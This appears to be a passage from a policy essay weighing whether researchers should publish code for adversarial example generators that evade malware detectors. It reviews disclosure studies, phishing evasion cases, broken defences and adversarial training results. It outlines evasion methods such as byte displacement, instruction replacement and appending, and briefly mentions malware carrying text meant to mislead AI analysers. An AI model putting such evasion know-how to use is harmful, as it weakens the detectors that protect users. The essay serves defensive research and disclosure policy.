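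Recorded exploitation dates can mislead. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered public records on 3,758 exploited flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest exploitation date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Just 875 had a date from a honeypot or similar sensor that had observed an attack. In a first version of the measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates exploit code was published, because one data collector had recorded publication as exploitation. Anyone using those dates to study the effect of exploit code would have found that attacks began the day the code was published.

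Kenna and Cyentia used detections by security devices, which should avoid that mistake. But those devices miss attacks they don't recognise, a serious limitation in applying the method to evasion tools.

### More attacks, or only earlier ones

Public information could make attacks happen sooner without increasing their number. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for the LSE Business Review. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner and attacks spread to more of the firms, but the total volume was about the same.

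Attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that defenders deployed countermeasures faster, so they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. They compared ways of announcing a flaw, not flaws with and without published code, so their result doesn't contradict Kenna and Cyentia's. It also applies poorly to detectors, because a patch can end attacks on a software bug, but if the vendor can only partly fix a detector, attacks that start earlier may not stop earlier.

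The acceleration was greater in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were busy. If that still holds, the acceleration may also be greater in 2026, when AI systems are reporting thousands of flaws.

Other studies have reached different results. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, but that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recount work by Bilge and Dumitraş on 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, in which the volume of attacks rose afterwards by a factor of up to 100,000. Because these results differ so much, it would be unwise to apply any one ratio from this literature to the university group's generator.

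The newest evidence comes from a sudden increase in disclosures after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month, which was 1.4% before the launch, fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to other large firms outside China.

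Publishing more flaws therefore doesn't seem to have helped attackers, at least in the first months. But these firms were disclosing bugs in software they could fix, and disclosing a bug doesn't mean publishing code that exploits it. An advisory about a patched bug helps an attacker much less than a working evasion tool would.

### How attackers get past learned detectors

There is much less evidence about attacks on machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Two years earlier, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples.

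The researchers then looked at a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for a person to check. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. Criminals had blurred or cropped a company's logo, changed the style of its name or left the name out. These methods took little effort and were effective, and the researchers found little resemblance between them and the mathematical attacks in research papers.

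Phishers seem to have invented these tricks independently of released tools. They have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in images, starting long before anyone released an adversarial example generator. But as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker produced it.

The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, because the researchers examined only pages the system was uncertain about. An adversarial example that made the system confident a page was harmless would never have reached the queue.

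A second case study explains why released generators may fail against large online services. Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before it relies on a model that judges the content of a post. The check for automated behaviour would probably catch a generator that submits thousands of variants. A spammer whose post is blocked also can't tell which of these defences blocked it. An antivirus product gives much less protection of this kind if an attacker can install a copy and test files in private.

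The third case was a contest in 2021, in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The contestants could see each detector's score. Four teams beat every detector with every page:

| Final rank | Queries to the detectors | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, who made their last submission on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
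| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. They used the fewest queries but took the longest, even though researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes. A released tool would mostly help someone who wanted to do what the fourth team did, using many queries in place of human skill.

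The winners had first planned a method that needed many queries. They changed their minds when they saw on the public leaderboard that the leading team had used only a few hundred. Nobody had given them any code, or even a description of the rival's method. Knowing that so few queries could be enough led them to try something else, and an attacker might get the same kind of help from a paper's headline result.

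Attackers may also have had few suitable released tools. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About half had public source code, but only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions, and most were about images.

### Why low use today is a weak guide

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies face too few adversarial attacks to justify hardening their models. Suppose that a model has accuracy A, that a fraction f of its inputs are adversarial and always fool it, and that a hardened model would do as well on those as on ordinary inputs. If every mistake costs the same, hardening pays only when the accuracy it gives up, z, satisfies

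z < A × f

With A at 95% and f at 1%, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. If hardening reduced a malware detector's accuracy by that much, it would be worthwhile only if about 9% of inputs were adversarial. Raff and colleagues point out that a successful attack can do far more damage than an ordinary mistake, which lowers the share of adversarial inputs needed to justify hardening. This applies to malware detectors, because one missed file can let an attacker into a whole network.

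The calculation also shows why today's low rate of attack is weak evidence of what would follow a release. While few attackers use adversarial examples, vendors have little reason to harden their products. Most detectors would therefore be unprepared for an easy-to-use generator, and f would rise before vendors adjusted.

None of these studies documents a criminal using a released adversarial example generator, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Litvak could find open-source libraries because attackers build them into their malware, whereas a generator stays on the attacker's computer and only the altered file reaches the victim. An investigator would have to recognise the generator from its changes to the file, and simple changes, such as extra bytes at the end, could have many other sources. If developers designed a generator to mark its output, misuse would be easier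 to trace, at least among attackers who didn't know how to remove the mark.

The same difficulty applies to malware containing text meant to mislead an AI analyser, the subject of *ALIBI*. Anyone can write such text, so finding it in a criminal's file shows that the criminal wanted to fool a language model, but not that they had read a paper or used a released tool. Wording copied from a published artifact, or a sample that matches a released generator's output, would be convincing evidence of a link.

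### Whether withholding code still delays anyone

Withholding code helps until someone rebuilds the tool from the paper and shares it. With the earlier figures, releasing the code raises attacks from one a day to ten, and 30% get past the retrained detector, so withholding it prevents 2.7 successful attacks a day. That adds up to 486 successful attacks if rebuilding and spreading the tool takes 180 days, or about 38 if it takes 14.

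AI systems have probably shortened this delay, because they can now write a good deal of attack code. Mosk reports results from ExploitBench, which measures the share of attack goals a model achieves when it tries to develop working exploits for software flaws in controlled environments. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most capable public model.

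The two lower scores better indicate what an ordinary criminal could have used in the first half of 2026, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Even those scores may be too high, since the public versions of the models restrict dangerous requests. But newer models have presumably improved on those scores, and a developer's restrictions do little once someone can run a capable model on their own computer.

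Writing an exploit for a known type of bug is also a different task from building an evasion generator. In another test that Mosk describes, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos Preview to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so a model could do well without having to hide anything from a detector.

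Evasion suits an AI agent because the agent can check its own work by running each altered file in a virtual machine and then submitting it to a copy of the detector. Himanshu Anand's 30-minute exploit started from the exact lines of code that the React patch had changed. A paper on evasion usually gives less detail, but an agent that can test thousands of attempts may not need every detail.

The ease of rebuilding tools from published descriptions could support opposite policies. Researchers could publish the code, because withholding it would slow defenders more than attackers, as Lent and colleagues already fear. Or they could publish less of the method, because a detailed description has become almost as useful as the tool itself.

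Which is right depends on whether the AI needs the paper. The earlier inequality, d > 1 − p/q, gives the share of the harm that defenders must prevent to justify publication. Here it is again with three sets of invented chances that attackers use the method:

| Situation | If the group stays silent | If it publishes the paper | If it adds the code | Harm defenders must prevent: paper only | Harm defenders must prevent: paper and code |
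|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the tool takes a specialist | 50% | 60% | 90% | 17% | 44% |
| An AI can rebuild it from the paper | 50% | 85% | 90% | 41% | 44% |
| An AI can invent it without the paper | 80% | 85% | 90% | 6% | 11% |

In the second situation, nearly all the harm comes from publishing the paper, so keeping the code private prevents almost none of it. The group would do better to leave out details of the method or give vendors more time before publishing. In the third, attackers would probably have the method anyway, so publishing everything does users little harm.

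Before deciding, the university group could test how much its paper would help an attacker. On a closed network, it could ask an AI agent to build a generator against the research detector with no help, then with the finding alone, and then with the draft paper. If the agent does no better with the paper, publishing it would give attackers little help. If the agent succeeds only with the paper, the group should reconsider how much of the method to print. The group would need to use models that attackers can get and repeat the trial when better ones come out, because a newer model may be able to build the tool from a description that was not enough for earlier ones.

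## Whether defenders gain from released tools

Publication can help users even if attackers also gain from it, as long as d, the share of harm that defenders prevent because they had warning, is large enough. Released tools could raise d by exposing defences that don't work, by helping vendors train better detectors and by letting security teams test the products they rely on. Researchers have clearly benefited in the first two ways, but they often needed only a good description of an attack, or code they could have got on request. There is much less evidence that ordinary security teams use such tools.

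### Exposing defences that don't work

Developers test a defence against existing attacks, but these tests give little evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker who studies it first. Researchers therefore also use adaptive attacks, which they design to beat a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020.

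Defences were often tested too weakly. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, designed an attack for each and beat them all. They found that most of the defended models were no better protected than a baseline model without the defence.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to a picture can then make the model's output jump, which makes it hard for an attacker to find the direction of change that increases the model's error. The developers reported that their best version classified 50.0% of pictures correctly under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged that direction over many nearby pictures, accuracy fell to 0.16%. That version had also been adversarially trained, which normally gives some protection, so adding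 k-Winners Take All had made the model easier to attack.

Another defence, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the model's scores change more than they should. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It caught none of the pictures made with the new attack, so it flagged ordinary pictures more often than attacked ones. The defence had relied on peculiarities of existing attacks that a new attack didn't need to share. An antivirus vendor could make the same mistake with the university group's generator by training its product to detect patterns specific to that generator, and then miss files altered in another way.

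Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but this doesn't mean that every published defence fails. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample, though they reported every one they had chosen. They also allow that some of the ideas might work in another form. Still, published defences have kept failing, and more than 50 had been broken by 2025.

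### What the re-tests needed

Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code for all thirteen defences, either publicly or by asking. One defence seemed strong partly because its code took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically this changes nothing, but on a computer it made the attacker's calculations unstable. Once they removed the step, they could break the defence. A reader with only the paper's description would have had little chance of noticing the step.

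This is good evidence that withholding code hinders research, though the code belonged to defences, which are much less dangerous to share than attacks. It also shows that access on request can be enough for a re-test when the authors reply. The code may still need repair, as Košťál and Jureček found with most of their generators.

Attack code mattered less. Tramèr and colleagues say that the techniques they needed were already well known, and that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They think nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Many of the original tests had missed weaknesses because the developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence.

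A released generator can therefore show that a detector is weak, but not that it is strong. If the university group published its generator and a vendor's product then blocked every file the generator produced, customers might feel safer than they should. They would learn more from a tester who knew the product and had time to attack it. Tramèr and colleagues did release their attack code, after contacting the developers of the defences, so that others could check the results. Allowing such checks is a sound reason to share code with reviewers and competing researchers, but a weaker reason to package it for everybody.

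### Training a detector on evasive files

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences on malware detectors. Most of the defences that its authors borrowed from image recognition worked badly, with the exception of adversarial training. For malware, adversarial training works roughly like this:

1. The developer alters malicious files from the training set until they fool the current detector, or come as close as possible.
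2. The altered files keep the label "malicious".
3. The detector trains on a mixture of altered and ordinary files.
4. The developer alters more files to fool the improved detector, and repeats the process.

For a file x with the correct label y, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

λ · max L(f(θ, x′), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(θ, x), y)

The first term is the detector's loss on x′, the most damaging altered version of the original file x that still behaves like x. The second is its loss on x. The weight λ is commonly 0.5, so the two terms count equally.

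Finding x′ is the slow part. For a picture it takes a few quick calculations, but a program has to keep working after it is altered, and producing a single altered file could take anywhere from 30 seconds to a few hours. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues made adversarial training practical for detectors that read a file's raw bytes. They stopped each attack early instead of waiting for the best possible result, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on thirteen servers. A full pass through the training data then took between one and ten days instead of several months.

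The tests used three kinds of attack. Displacement moves blocks of instructions and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones. Appending adds bytes that never run. Before a detector had trained on these attacks, displacement succeeded 90% of the time, appending 84% and replacement 26%. After a detector had trained on the kind of attack it then faced, the best results were 5% for displacement, 30% for appending and 6% for replacement. The tests assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector, which makes the improvement more impressive.

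Training on attacks protected a detector well only when the attacks were aimed at that detector. When Lucas and colleagues trained on files with randomly moved instructions, displacement attacks still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on aimed changes. Training on random replacements gave no protection. This suggests that a fixed collection of altered files is less useful to defenders than a tool that makes new ones. The collection that Košťál and Jureček released did make a detector harder to evade, but its files stay the same as the detector improves.

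### The cost, and attacks the detector hasn't seen

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the most robust detector from each training method and added a new method called GreedyBlock. The table gives each attack's success rate. The ranges for displacement and appending depend on how much the attacker could enlarge the file.

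| What the detector trained on | Displacement | Replacement | Appending | Unaltered malware detected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files only | 78–99% | 26% | 65–95% | 96% | Not given |
| Displacement | 5–11% | 13% | 36–71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Replacement | 57–88% | 7% | 70–94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Appending | 50–80% | 19% | 19–50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three attacks | 10–21% | 13% | 9–33% | 91% | 173 days |
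| GreedyBlock | 5–16% | 10% | 8–17% | 96% | 11 days |

The detection rates apply to a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. The computing times for the first four kinds of adversarial training are estimates of the total work, which could be split across several machines.

Training a detector against one attack protected it unevenly against the others. Training on displacement helped against all three, but a detector trained on replacement was about as easy to fool by appending as one with no adversarial training. Adversarial training could also make a detector miss ordinary malware. When Lucas and colleagues trained one on files with larger amounts of appended data, the share it caught fell from 96% to 17%.

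A small loss of accuracy can still be worth accepting. In one of the 2023 experiments, training on displacement reduced the detection of ordinary malware from 96.1% to 94.6%, while the attack's success rate fell from 90% to about 10%. If f is the share of malware that attackers alter in this way, and every missed file does the same harm, the training pays when

80 × f > 1.5 × (1 − f)

which means when f is above about 1.8%.

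The most useful test for the release question involved changes that the detector had not trained on. Lucas and colleagues modified the code of MAB-Malware, one of the public generators that followed Endgame's gym, and ran it against their detector trained on all three attacks. That detector classified 49% of the altered files correctly, compared with 23% for the original detector. Roughly half still evaded detection, although some of the altered files may no longer have worked.

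This is a clear case of a released evasion tool helping defenders. Without a generator built by someone else, the researchers would have known only how their detector performed against the attacks they had chosen to train it on. But they are specialists who could have asked for the code, so they may not have needed a public release.

### Hardening without a working attack

GreedyBlock weakens the argument that vendors need a working generator to improve their products. It changes blocks of bytes to whatever is most likely to fool the current detector, without checking whether the file still runs. The resulting files generally don't run, so a criminal couldn't use them, but the detector still learns from them. During training, the method also hides random parts of the input to stop the detector from relying on a few bytes.

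The strongest attack succeeded 17% of the time against the best GreedyBlock detector, compared with 33% against the detector trained on working examples of all three attacks. The GreedyBlock detector also caught as much ordinary malware as the detector without adversarial training. Training it took about 11 days on a single server, longer than the "hours" in the paper's title, though the quickest models took about a day.

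The result probably overstates the best detector's robustness somewhat. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 detectors with different settings, attacked them all and reported the most robust, using the same 100 malicious files to choose that detector and to measure its robustness. The attacks took several months. The researchers have since found a way to predict which detectors will do well, which would cut the number to attack from 375 to 50, but a vendor would still need working attacks for the final check. They also tested GreedyBlock only against the three familiar attacks, all of which require unpacked 32-bit Windows programs. Criminals can use other methods, including the ordinary packing tool that worked well in the 2018 experiments.

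Even so, a vendor can apparently do much of the hardening itself once it knows how an attack works. Lucas and colleagues designed GreedyBlock to change adjacent bytes because displacement and appending attacks do the same. They needed to know that pattern, which a paper can describe, more than they needed a finished tool. Vendors would then need the university group's generator mainly to check that the retrained product is harder to evade.

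Attack code also improves when defenders use it. When Lucas and colleagues extended their 2023 experiments from 200 files to 126,009, they found and fixed faults in the earlier attack code that could break the altered programs. This is a benefit of sharing code, but not necessarily of sharing it with everybody, because four of the researchers had helped write the earlier version.

### Whether security teams use the research

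Vendors with machine-learning researchers can retrain a detector, but most organisations depend on people in other jobs, such as malware analysts, who take suspicious programs apart to find out what they do. For *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 analysts from 15 companies and compared the analysts' difficulties with 45 research papers on countering evasive malware.

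The interviews were about tricks that make malware hard to analyse rather than adversarial examples, so they are only indirect evidence about generators. But they show how much published security research reaches the people it is meant to help.

| Evasion technique | Research papers that address it | Analysts who called it the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation, which disguises what the code does | 19 | 9 |
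| Anti-disassembly, which makes tools misread the program's instructions | 2 | 6 |
| Anti-debugging, which stops an analyst from stepping through the program | 7 | 3 |
| Anti-sandbox, in which malware hides its behaviour in a test environment | 19 | 2 |

Two of the papers belong in two rows. Researchers had paid a lot of attention to anti-sandbox tricks and very little to anti-disassembly. Few analysts considered anti-sandbox tricks their main problem, partly because they can often get around them by running the malware on a real computer.

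Obfuscation is more worrying because analysts still named it most often as their hardest problem, even though researchers had published many countermeasures. Yong Wong and colleagues suspect that something prevents the research from reaching practice, but they leave the reasons for later study. Obfuscation may simply be hard, which would also explain why researchers work on it. The number of papers doesn't show whether good tools went unused or the tools never worked well enough.

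The analysts' comments suggest that a tool's usefulness in daily work matters more than its availability. Four mentioned angr, a free program for analysing software, but one said it had "very limited applications in malware analysis" and that a debugger served him better. Analysts had little need for new tools against anti-debugging because existing ones, such as ScyllaHide, already dealt with most of it. One analyst's team updates its own sandbox to handle each new trick it encounters, so that the next person doesn't have to do it by hand.

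Analysts are also short of time. Another analyst described guessing at a setting and rerunning the malware, which takes two minutes, instead of spending two more hours working out what the code does. Someone that short of time is unlikely to repair an abandoned research program and collect malware for it. Most of these analysts had more than seven years in the field, and their employers included IBM and Mandiant. A company with three security staff would probably find that work even harder.

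The interviews support Lent and colleagues' claim that defenders are busy, but busy defenders may also lack the time to use released code. A small team would gain more from a service that tests its product and reports the result, or from a vendor that does the work for all its customers.

### How many vendors have to respond

The earlier inequality can show how much this matters. Let u be the share of users whose vendor retrains its detector after publication, and let e be the share of otherwise successful attacks that retraining stops. If nothing else protects users, then

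d = u × e

Training on displacement attacks cut their success rate from 90% to about 10%, so e, the proportional drop in success, is about 89%. Against the unfamiliar changes made by MAB-Malware, the success rate fell only from 77% to 51%, so e is 34%. The share of users whose vendors must respond is the threshold from the earlier invented example (17% for a paper alone, 44% with the code) divided by e.

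| Attack that users face after publication | Paper only | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|
| The kind the detector trained on | About 19% | 50% |
| Changes it hasn't seen | About half | Not enough even if every vendor retrains |

The figures combine real results from research detectors with invented chances of attack, so they are not forecasts. They do show why the case for releasing code depends on what attackers do with it. Retraining by half the market could be enough if attackers run the generator as published, but if they use the code to develop new changes, defenders who retrain against the original version may never catch up.

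### When the person evading a model needs protection

So far, the detector has protected users and evasion has harmed them, but these roles can be reversed. Suppose, as another invented example, that a free tool makes small changes to portraits so that a face-recognition company can't match them to a name. The tool generates adversarial examples, but its users are trying to protect their privacy. They benefit as soon as they can download it, without waiting for a vendor to retrain a model.

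Ordinary coordinated disclosure would defeat the purpose of a tool that protects photographs from face recognition. Its developers would first report their method to the face-recognition company, which would have time to make its model resistant before anyone could use the tool. Restricting access to people with an academic email address could be just as unhelpful, because most people who want to protect their photographs don't have one.

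Suppose a researcher finds a way to remove the changes. The researcher should warn the tool's developers first, even though it is their tool that attacks a model. They may be able to improve it for future portraits, but they can't update portraits that somebody has already copied. An embargo gives those portraits no lasting protection, and during it people keep posting new ones that they believe are safe. The researcher could announce the weakness early, so that users can stop relying on the tool, but withhold the program that removes the protection.

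A rule to "warn the vendor" or to wait until a defence is in place doesn't define which side counts as the defender. The defender is usually obvious for malware. For a tool that hides people from a model, authors have to ask who is harmed when the model works and when it fails, and then warn the people who can reduce that harm.
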